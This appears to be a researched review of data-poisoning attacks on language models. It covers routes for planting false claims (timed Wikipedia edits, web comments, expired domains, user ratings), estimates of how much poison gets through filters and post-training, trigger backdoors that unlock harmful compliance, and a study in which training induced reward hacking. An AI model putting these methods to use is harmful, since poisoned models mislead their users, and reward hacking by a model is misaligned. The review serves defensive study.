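# Poisoning a language model's beliefs with plausible factual claims

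## What does it mean to poison a model's beliefs?

Belief poisoning is an attack in which someone places false or slanted claims in the text a language model learns from, so that the model comes to hold and use them. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained a model on text that included short dialogues in which California is larger than Texas. Texas is actually more than one and a half times as large as California. When asked whether Texas has the greater area, the finished chatbot answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave wrong areas for both. The question contained no password or odd phrase, so anyone who raised the subject could have got the same answer.

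A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, it learns to predict the next token in text that developers collect mostly from the web, often trillions of tokens. Most of what a model can later recite about state areas or printer brands comes from pretraining. Developers sometimes update a model by resuming this training on newly collected text, which is called continual pretraining. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model imitates sample answers (supervised fine-tuning), learns from comparisons of better and worse answers (preference training) and practises to raise a score (reinforcement learning). Pretraining is the natural target for an outsider because companies often check their post-training data by hand, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas nobody can read a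 whole pretraining set. The poisoning rate is the attacker's share of the training tokens. At a rate of 0.1%, the attacker supplies a billion tokens in every trillion.

### Backdoors and beliefs

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. Most research on data poisoning has studied backdoors, which are learned behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The taxonomy dates the first backdoor to 2017, when Gu and colleagues trained image classifiers to mislabel any picture with a small patch added to it. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that as few as a hundred training examples could make a language model misjudge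 or garble texts that mention a chosen phrase ("James Bond" in most of the tests), without reducing its accuracy on other texts.

Attacks that use triggers still dominate the field. Three of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried depend on a trigger, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends the method from chatbots' text to software agents' actions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) chose the title *Misinformation Without Triggers* to contrast their work with such attacks.

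A backdoor affects people whose prompts contain the trigger, which may be only the attacker if the trigger is a rare string of characters. A poisoned belief can affect every user who brings up the topic. The two can overlap, because a trigger such as "James Bond" is also a topic, and a model that rates every text about a given politician as positive has something close to a slanted opinion.

Defenders can also search for a backdoor's trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe a family of methods that try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, but these don't work on a false belief about Texas, which has no trigger. However, a backdoor stays dormant in ordinary testing, whereas one plain question about Texas may well expose the false belief. It is hard to know which question to ask, though, out of everything a model might have wrong.

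Text planted to change beliefs can also look different from text planted to create a backdoor. To make a model produce gibberish on cue, Zhang and colleagues trained it on dialogues full of random characters, which a filter for garbled text might catch. Their belief dialogues were ordinary English about printers and rivers, and the team expected most filters to let such text through. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) similarly argue in *Layer of Truth* that existing filters target spam and toxicity, and a plausible sentence that contradicts a known fact is neither. But backdoor text can look innocent too. Wan and colleagues built some of their poison entirely from correctly labelled examples so that a human reviewer would not notice it.

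Gibberish on cue is hard to explain as an accident, but a wrong area for Texas could easily be one, since models often get facts wrong. The chatbot's answer about the two states also gave Texas the higher population density, which is false but was not a target of the attack. A reader of that answer could not tell the planted error from the model's own. To separate the two, researchers use a matched truthful control, a second model that gets the same training on the same amount of text, with true statements in place of the false ones. Comparison models matter because a model can make similar errors without being poisoned. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading posts about Australian bushfires and asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires. The models' answers were far too high, but models trained only on neutral text often inflated the number as well. Someone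 examining a commercial chatbot has no such control to compare it with.

### Measuring a belief

"Belief" here means a model's measurable tendency to prefer one claim over a competing one and to use the claim it prefers. It implies nothing about consciousness. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses much the same convention, calling a fact believed when the model "behaves as if it does" believe it.

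The preference half of that definition has a simple measure. Churina and colleagues give the model a prompt and compare the probabilities it assigns to a true and a false answer:

log p(true answer | prompt) − log p(false answer | prompt)

A positive result means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, a negative result means the reverse, and zero means the two are equally likely. In an invented example using natural logarithms, the model gives "Texas", the true answer, a probability of 0.6 and "California" 0.02 before poisoning. The difference between the log probabilities is about +3.4, which is equivalent to odds of 30 to 1 in favor of the true answer. After poisoning, "Texas" has a probability of 0.2 and "California" 0.5, so the difference is about −0.9, or 2.5 to 1 in favor of the false answer. The remaining probability in each case belongs to other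 continuations, such as a refusal or a question to the user.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Every term is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to score lower. Tian and Rizoiu correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens when they ask their models direct questions. Zhang and colleagues largely avoid the problem by comparing a sentence with a version that swaps the brands, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and "Epson makes more ink-efficient printers than HP". Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) swap names in the same way in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

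This measure compares only two candidate answers and ignores everything else the model might write. If the true answer has a probability of 0.01 and the false one 0.001 (invented numbers again), the score is +2.3, which favors the true answer, but the model will almost certainly write neither. The model can also assert the answer that scores lower. In three model families, Tian and Rizoiu found responses that asserted the planted falsehood even though the true answer scored higher. They found no responses that asserted the truth when the falsehood scored higher, so a score that favors the truth is less reliable than one that favors the falsehood.

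Poisoning can weaken a model's preference for a true answer without reversing it, and a test that checks only which answer ranks first will miss the change. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model on false capitals and examined the facts for which it still ranked the true capital first. On those facts, the true capital led by only 0.15 log units per token, compared with 18.4 in a model with truthful training.

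A model may prefer a claim without using it in other tasks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use the broader idea of belief depth, which covers whether an implanted claim turns up in related tasks, survives challenge and has an internal representation like that of genuine knowledge. They implant claims mainly through synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all treat the claim as true. One model learned that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, and the researchers tested it by having it write code for a smart oven. Another learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a passage stating the law, it could identify the law as false. Whether that model "believes" in inverse cube gravity depends on which task one counts. Tian and Rizoiu use the term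 "audit gap" for the related difference between what a direct question shows about a belief and what the model does with it.

### What the planted text can contain

Teaching a model false facts is the most straightforward case of poisoning its beliefs. Zhang and colleagues taught models that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, and Churina and colleagues used pairs of true and false answers, such as 79 and 78 for the atomic number of gold. Anyone who thinks to check such claims can compare them with the right answer.

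Most slanted comparisons have no correct answer. Whether Citroën gives better roadside assistance than Renault depends on the country, the year and the customer, and for product pairs like this Zhang and colleagues picked the favoured brand at random. The log-likelihood measure still works if the attacker's choice replaces the false answer and its rival replaces the true one. But the result then shows only that the model favours one option. Showing that poisoning caused the preference requires a comparison with an unpoisoned model. The same would apply to comparisons of people, such as two candidates or two surgeons.

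Misleading framings attach a true figure to the wrong thing. In January 2020, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people during the bushfire season, 24 of whom faced charges over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arsonists arrested. To test the wording separately from the number, Tian and Rizoiu also wrote passages that would pass a check of the figure alone, because they kept the correct 24 but described those people as arrested for arson. Models trained on these passages often repeated the claim that they had been arrested.

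The hardest material to object to consists of true or harmless statements that an attacker picks for their side effects. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss reward hacking, which means gaming the score on a task instead of doing the task, but don't demonstrate it. This training could raise or lower how often a model hacked rewards. They present the work as preliminary. It stretches the notion of belief poisoning somewhat, because the change that matters is in the model's behavior and the documents may contain no false claims.

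### Training and retrieval

A false web page can reach users without being used in training, because many assistants fetch pages while they answer, which is called retrieval, and may repeat what they read. Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how an invented ranking led both systems to present the author, a BBC technology journalist, as the best hot-dog eater among their peers. The trick took 20 minutes. Vassilev and colleagues treat control over training data and control over the resources a model reads at run time as separate attacker capabilities. Retrieval poisoning, when it works, takes less effort than poisoning training data. The PoisonedRAG attack by Zou and colleagues, which *TRIS* (2026) summarises, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question, provided the attacker could add to the collection that the system searched.

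Retrieved falsehoods and those learned in training call for different remedies. A retrieved falsehood should drop out of the model's answers once the page is gone from the search results, but one learned in training stays in the model's weights even if the page is deleted. Slocum and colleagues compared claims they had trained into models with claims they had put in the prompt, in the most convincing wording they could find. When a second model argued against the claims, the prompted models often gave them up, while the trained models mostly defended them. A prompt is only a stand-in for a fetched page, but the result suggests that a falsehood learned in training is harder to correct by argument.

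Sutradhar and Roger show that training can narrow this difference. When they put a false fact in the prompt of an unmodified 8-billion-parameter model, it treated the fact as its own knowledge, without naming the prompt as the source, in 9% of responses to simple questions. After training on ten thousand other facts supplied in the same format, it did so in 86%. The same web page can also reach a model by both routes, since an assistant may fetch it today and a developer may collect it for training next year. A wrong answer from a chatbot with web access is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that anyone has poisoned its training.

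### Who would do it, and with what powers

Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies might poison a model so that chatbots recommend their products, and that others might do it to shift public opinion. Graf and colleagues add sabotage, making the model itself worse, for instance by having it answer with nonsense on certain topics. People can also poison a model without intending to. Whoever wrote the bushfire posts was, as far as anyone knows, writing for other people on Facebook, but a model trained on those posts would learn the same claims.

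Studies differ in what they assume the attacker can do, and it is hard to compare their results without knowing these assumptions. Churina and colleagues assume the most. Their continual pretraining text consists only of statements about the chosen facts, and their "poison ratio" is the share of those statements that are false, so a ratio of 50% is not comparable to a poisoning rate of 0.1% of all tokens. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker insert documents with any content up to a fixed share of the pretraining text. Their attacker does not know the model's design, cannot choose when in training the documents appear and has no control over post-training. They still assume that the attacker can get text into the training data, which is the difficult part. The attacker in Graf and colleagues is an ordinary web user who can post on other people's pages and use public filtering tools. This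 attacker never sees the training data or the model and does not know which pages a developer will collect, so whether any given post ends up in a training set is a matter of chance.

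## Can an outsider get claims into the training data?

A claim on a web page goes through several steps before a model learns from it. First, a crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, has to fetch the page. The developer then extracts the readable text from the page's code, throws out pages that fail its filters, removes duplicates and sometimes has another language model rewrite what is left. Outsiders control only what they put on the page. Many published training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases new crawls of the web throughout the year, so researchers can run the later steps themselves and see what gets through.

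### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Researchers had written hundreds of papers about attackers who could alter training data before Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider could do it. They found two ways, one of which is to buy expired domains. Publishers often release datasets of captioned images as lists of web addresses and captions, leaving each user to download the pictures. Some of the listed domains have since expired, and whoever buys one can choose the pictures that later users receive from it. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. The team bought a few such domains, served no pictures from them and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method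 and found none.

This vulnerability matters less for text. The buyer of a domain can't alter the captions, and Common Crawl stores copies of the pages, so a later change of owner doesn't affect an existing crawl. Six of the datasets now also publish checksums, which let users detect a swapped picture.

The other opening was Wikipedia. It forbids crawling the live site and instead publishes snapshots, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but an edit on the page when the snapshot is taken stays in that copy permanently. The snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour.

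Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that if someone made one well-timed false edit to every Wikipedia article, 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot. They combined the uncertainty in the timing with 18 months of records of how quickly editors reverted changes, and they counted doubtful cases as failures. Nobody could edit every article in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses. The figure is better read as the average chance that a single edit succeeds, and an attacker who cared about one article could keep trying. It assumes that each edit is made at the best moment, which the team worked out with hindsight.

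The same calculation for 35 other languages gave a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

Even a successful Wikipedia edit reaches only the developers who use a snapshot that includes it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The Wikipedia text in their pretraining data dates from March 2023, more than two years before the models came out, so no later edit could have reached pretraining by that route. Wikipedia also makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the pretraining dataset. It carries more weight in midtraining, a shorter stage on selected material after pretraining,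 where 3% of the text consists of questions and answers generated from Wikipedia.

### From a comment to a training set

Graf and colleagues studied a larger and more scattered target, the comment sections under ordinary web pages. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in the final training set. It multiplies three factors:

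P(inclusion) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

An outsider's chance of getting a claim into the training data depends on three things. The page must be injectable, meaning that an outsider can put text on it. The text must be captured, meaning that it is still there after a crawler fetches the page and extraction software reduces it to plain text. The page must then pass the developer's filters.

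For the first factor, the team searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They estimated the other two using stored copies of pages, to avoid disturbing real websites. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers that an attacker might post, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for Dolma 3. The table traces a million crawled pages through the process, assuming the attacker posts on every page that has comments.

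| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%, of the pages that reach them. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. Multiplying the paper's step-by-step figures gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13% of documents, although its introduction gives 0.15%.

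The filters would have removed most of these pages even without the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference Graf and colleagues don't regard as significant. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment under a long article probably has little effect on the result.

They point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of documents after it. Since filtering shrinks the total, planted comments would make up more than 0.13% of the finished dataset. But reaching that share would require posting on every page with comments, which is as unrealistic as editing every Wikipedia article.

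At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to attempt roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get 250 documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because earlier experiments had found that number enough to implant a backdoor, but a false belief might need a different number. Only 3.4% of the attempted pages would have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 times, which the team considers feasible with automated commenting.

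### Advertisements

Anyone can pay to show an advertisement on thousands of sites, but its text is unlikely to end up in Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots there and found no text advertisements. Sites usually leave an empty slot that the reader's browser fills after the page loads, and Common Crawl saves the page without running that step.

Some crawlers run a page's scripts, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a real browser. Most of the ad slots now filled, but about three-quarters of the ad units were frames from other sites, whose content isn't part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser; it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. The result applies only to ads that networks place automatically, because the team left out sponsored articles, which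 a site publishes as part of its own content.

### Rewriting by another model

*From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for phones, treats rewriting as standard practice. The developers used a language model to rewrite about 84 billion tokens of text with mediocre educational scores as textbook or blog prose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of rewriting web text and uses the best one to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

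Paraphrasing removes some kinds of planted text far more often than others. Graf and colleagues tested four attacks, each on roughly 250 to 300 pages that had already passed every filter. They planted the text and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one product or company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages. Random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2%, and text meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. In an attack that pairs harmful answers with a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%.

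Paraphrasing keeps a text's meaning, so a belief claim can still influence a model after losing all of its original words, unlike a trigger, which depends on exact wording. If a developer rewrote every page and the two-thirds figure held, the inclusion probability would fall only from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

That figure comes from one model and one instruction, and other rewriting methods could do better or worse. *From Data to Device* used an instruction that shortens the text, and suggests this tends to drop colloquial and non-educational passages, which would include many comments. But the paper also rewrote text that a stricter quality filter would have thrown away, so a false claim that survived the rewriting would re-enter the training data as textbook prose.

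### How far to trust the estimate

The 3.4% is the least reliable number in the calculation because it includes every page where comments appear, whether or not an attacker could post there. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages, about 23%, accepted comments without an account. If only those pages count, and they pass the later steps at the same rate, the inclusion probability drops to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share. The attacker would then need to try about 820,000 pages to get 250 documents included.

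Even an open comment form may have a spam filter or moderator that the stored page doesn't show. The simulation also replaced comments that were already online, which had therefore passed any checks the site has. The team did post comments on private test sites running WordPress, the most common comment platform, and one example they show reached the extracted text intact. But those sites were set to allow anonymous comments, so the test provides little evidence about moderation.

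Other features of real training would help an attacker. Inclusion counts a document once, but Ettinger and colleagues repeated the highest-quality web pages up to seven times in the final mix, so a model could train on a comment on one of those pages several times. They also drew 5.9% of their midtraining text from questions and answers generated from Reddit. The HalfLife estimate doesn't count forum posts that enter this way.

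The estimate also rests on a single set of filters. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers, including Poison Fountain, which generates fluent text and code with deliberate errors. They put its text through the filters of three public datasets. DCLM's filters let through 0.1% of it, FineWeb's 13.0% and C4's 50.8%. Part of the spread arises because some of the filters are stricter with all text. Ordinary crawled pages passed at rates of 0.2%, 8.7% and 15.3%, respectively. An estimate like that of Graf and colleagues could therefore be many times higher or lower with another developer's filters.

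Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also examined real crawls of eight web addresses where people had disclosed that they were serving generated text to crawlers. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them and no generated text from the other five. Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain. Most of the rest came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with near-nonsense.

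Pages in Common Crawl can still be filtered out of a training set, so the team searched two of the crawls in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls, and one was in FineWeb. In the team's reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages passed, which predicts about one page out of 36. This agreement is thin evidence because it rests on a single page, but simulated pipelines can rarely be checked against a real dataset. The page was gibberish from the developer's own website, so it shows that junk can get through the filters, but not how easily an outsider can plant a claim on someone else's site.

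There is no comparable evidence on whether outsiders can get claims into the training data of the largest AI companies. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that companies don't publish what their commercial crawlers fetch or store. A company might discard comment sections, or it might collect far more forum posts than Common Crawl does.

### Ratings from users

Someone who can't get a text into pretraining might still influence post-training by rating a chatbot's answers. Many companies let users mark answers as good or bad and use some of these ratings in preference training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) considers an attacker who has only an ordinary user account. The attacker chooses the prompts and ratings, but the model writes all the answers. The attacker therefore has to find prompts that sometimes lead the model to state a falsehood, and then rate those answers as good.

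The team simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned, and then had it choose between a true and a false statement about a "wag", an invented animal. The attack raised the share of false choices from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the question that users would later ask. With false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%, and 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a share of 73%. The team concluded that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their proportion.

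These multiple-choice results overstate what a user would see. When the team asked open questions about the invented animals or the financial news, the model mostly went back to its earlier answers, even with 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, the planted content appeared in 16% of answers. In terms of the earlier definition of belief, the model had come to prefer the false claim when someone offered it but rarely used it unprompted.

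The indirect method seems to be more of an obstacle than preference training itself. When the researchers wrote the false answers straight into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, the model gave the planted answer to 93% of open questions. The indirect attack worked better on code. With only 200 poisoned ratings, the model wrote an insecure version of a web request in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already tends to do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

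The training method matters too. Most of the tests used KTO, which learns from individual good and bad ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, Hillel and colleagues report figures of only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions about the invented animals. They call these effects comparable to the main results, which seems to overstate the similarity.

All of this assumes that a company trains on users' ratings without removing suspicious ones, and that answers to contrived prompts go into the same pool as everyday conversations. The team worked with simulated logs and small open models, so they could not test whatever safeguards commercial systems have. They also did not go beyond about 10,000 ratings. If the absolute number of poisoned ratings matters, rather than their share, a much larger pool of honest ones would offer little protection, but nobody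 has shown that at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

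## How much poison is needed, and does it survive post-training?

In the experiments with users' ratings, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total. Similarly, how practical it is to poison pretraining depends on whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, which grows with the training set, or only a fixed number of documents, in which case a larger training set gives no protection. The effect also has to survive post-training, because the public normally uses a model only after that stage. Few teams have studied this directly, since nearly every combination of poison and model size requires training another model from scratch.

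### A hundred comparisons in one training set

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Their belief attack covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. For each comparison they generated 50 questions, used 40 in the poison and kept 10 for testing. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or 100 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on sample conversations and safe answers, and applied preference training with the same datasets.

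On the held-out questions, the poisoned models gave the attacker's answer the higher probability more often than unpoisoned models with the same post-training did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues plot the increases on a bar chart with an axis from 0 to 25 percentage points but don't give exact values, so the size of the increases can only be estimated.

Their abstract says that three of the four attacks, including this one, "measurably persist" through post-training. They call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect afterwards, so an increase of a few points would qualify. They give only sample answers from the models before post-training, so readers can't calculate from the paper how much of the effect post-training removed.

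The abstract also reports persistence at a poisoning rate of only 0.001%. That result is for the triggered gibberish attack, the most potent of the four. The team did not test the other three, including the attack on beliefs, below 0.1%.

### One comparison at a time

Graf and colleagues trained smaller models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, or about 52 billion tokens for the largest. They reused three of Zhang and colleagues' product comparisons (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna), but poisoned each model on only one of them. For each comparison, they wrote 60 short questions with answers, put 40 into the training data and tested on the other 20. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, without preference training.

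The table gives the percentage-point change in how often a model preferred the attacker's side, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size. The poison in these runs looked like a dialogue, with labels for the user and the assistant.

| Model size | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
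| 65M | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the unpoisoned 1.3B model preferred the attacker's side 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The figure was 71.2% with 0.01% poison and 71.5% with 0.1%, so a tenfold increase in poison added almost nothing. At both levels, the model still preferred the other side in more than a quarter of the tests.

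Fine-tuning removed most of the effect. At the highest poisoning rate, the 65M model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest models kept less than 15%. In the 1.3B model, the poisoning rate no longer made much difference, with remaining shifts of +2.3, +3.3 and +2.6 points at 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. In the 709M model, the highest rate left the smallest shift, which suggests differences of a point or two are noise.

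Graf and colleagues also tried poison with plain "Q" and "A" labels and poison with no labels, since a filter could easily catch dialogue labels. Before fine-tuning, all three formats shifted preferences by 17 to 21 points at the 0.1% rate. After fine-tuning, the shifts at 1.3B were +2.6 for the dialogue format, +2.2 for "Q" and "A", and −0.3 for unlabeled text. In the two smallest models, however, the unlabeled poison lasted better than the dialogues (+9.0 against +7.4 at 65M), so the 1.3B result doesn't show that unlabeled comments are harmless.

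The team tested each model in the format of its poison before fine-tuning and in the format of the finished chatbot afterwards, so some of the drop may come from the change in format rather than a loss of the preference. Model size and poison format had roughly the opposite effects in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where a triggered behavior survived post-training better in larger models, and usually better when the poison was ordinary prose instead of chat.

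### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues report that planted preferences persist, while Graf and colleagues found that little of these preferences remained in the larger models they tested. The results are compatible if the increases in Zhang and colleagues' bar chart were only a few points. Judging by the chart's scale, at least some seem to have been larger, so the difference probably needs an explanation.

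The amount of poison per claim doesn't explain why Graf and colleagues' models kept less of the preference than Zhang and colleagues' models did, even though more poison might be expected to make a preference last longer. Zhang and colleagues' 100 comparisons apparently shared a budget of 100 million tokens, or about 1 million each, while a single comparison in Graf and colleagues' 1.3B model received about 52 million tokens at the highest rate.

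Repetition might explain why they didn't. Assuming about 50 tokens per text, each of Graf and colleagues' 40 texts would have appeared about 26,000 times in that model's training data. Under the same assumption, each of Zhang and colleagues' 4,000 dialogues would have appeared about 500 times. A model trained on the same few sentences thousands of times may learn the sentences more than the preference. Testing this would require varying the number of different texts while keeping the number of tokens fixed, which neither team did.

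Learning a hundred slanted comparisons at once may also teach a model a general tendency to get comparisons wrong, since all 50 of Zhang and colleagues' factual comparisons favored the wrong answer. Testing the model on comparisons outside the poison would reveal this tendency, but the paper reports results only for the poisoned ones. The tendency would not explain the shift in product comparisons, because the team picked the favored brand at random.

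Format could still matter, because Zhang and colleagues wrapped their dialogues in the chat formats of five existing models, which made their poison resemble post-training conversations more closely and in more varied ways. Labels alone can't explain the gap, since Graf and colleagues' labeled dialogues also fell to +2.6 points at 1.3B. Nobody has compared one dialogue format with five.

Model size alone can't explain it either, because Zhang and colleagues' 604M and 1B models are close in size to Graf and colleagues' 709M and 1.3B models. The studies do differ in the amount of training relative to size. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on 100 billion tokens, which is about 165 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest, while Graf and colleagues used 40 for every model. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern by size in their belief results and suggest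 that incomplete training may be the reason, since they used only 5% of the data in a full training run for this family of models.

The post-training recipe is perhaps the most promising explanation. Zhang and colleagues' effect seems to have lasted better even though they added a stage of preference training, so the number of stages is not the reason. But the two teams fine-tuned on different data, and longer or more varied fine-tuning could plausibly erase more. Checking this would take fairly little compute, because a researcher could apply each recipe to the other team's pretrained models without repeating the pretraining. Neither team used reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how it affects a planted belief.

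### False medical claims

Both teams measured which of two answers a model chose. Alber, Oermann and colleagues at the hospital system NYU Langone instead measured harmful output, with clinicians judging the harm, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025.

The researchers used The Pile, a public training set that includes medical literature from PubMed. In the experiment with the least poison, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. According to the passage of the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the poison consisted of 2,000 articles and raised harmful content by 4.8%. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the poisoning.

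This result concerns false claims without a trigger, unlike Zhang and colleagues' result at 0.001%. It is also stronger evidence than the brand comparisons in one respect, because the false claims had an effect even though a training set that includes PubMed presumably contains many true statements about vaccines. But 4.8% is a modest increase, and a model can produce harmful text more often while still preferring the true answer to most questions. The reported figure also does not show how much of the effect would survive post-training.

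### 250 documents for a backdoor

The strongest evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents, regardless of model size, comes from backdoor experiments. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They scaled the clean text with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. The team trained 72 models, three for each of 24 configurations.

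The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13B model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as success, and the rises at the end of training exceeded 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model.

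The team also tested a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. They added this backdoor to a 6.9B model by resuming its pretraining from a checkpoint halfway through. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly at all on their share of the data.

They also planted a backdoor while fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so that it complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For this experiment they fitted a formula to the success rate, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the total number of examples:

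success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 to reach an 80% success rate, and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so it is safer to conclude only that the size of the set hardly affects the number of poisoned examples needed within the range they tested.

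However, 250 is not a general threshold. When the team varied the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, the number of examples needed for the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 20 to 90. They also leave open whether more complex behaviors need more poison. Most of the backdoors they discuss make a model produce something like gibberish or repetition, and they name belief manipulation as one of two exceptions.

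Souly and colleagues simulated post-training for the language-switch attack by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. This brought the attack's success close to zero in the 6.9B model, and about 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training.

### Why beliefs may need more

A backdoor's trigger is usually a string that rarely occurs in ordinary text, so adding more clean text gives a model almost no examples of the trigger followed by normal text. False claims about Texas are different because a larger training set also contains more true statements about Texas.

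A simple model shows how this could change the result. Suppose that a language model's confidence in a claim matched how often its training text stated the claim. With f false statements and t true ones, the false answer would have a probability of

f / (f + t)

To bring this to one half, the attacker needs as many false statements as there are true ones. Suppose ordinary text states a fact once in every 10 million tokens. A training set of 100 billion tokens then contains 10,000 true statements of it, and one of 10 trillion tokens contains a million, so the attacker needs a hundred times as many false statements for the larger set. For a fact like this, the attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of documents.

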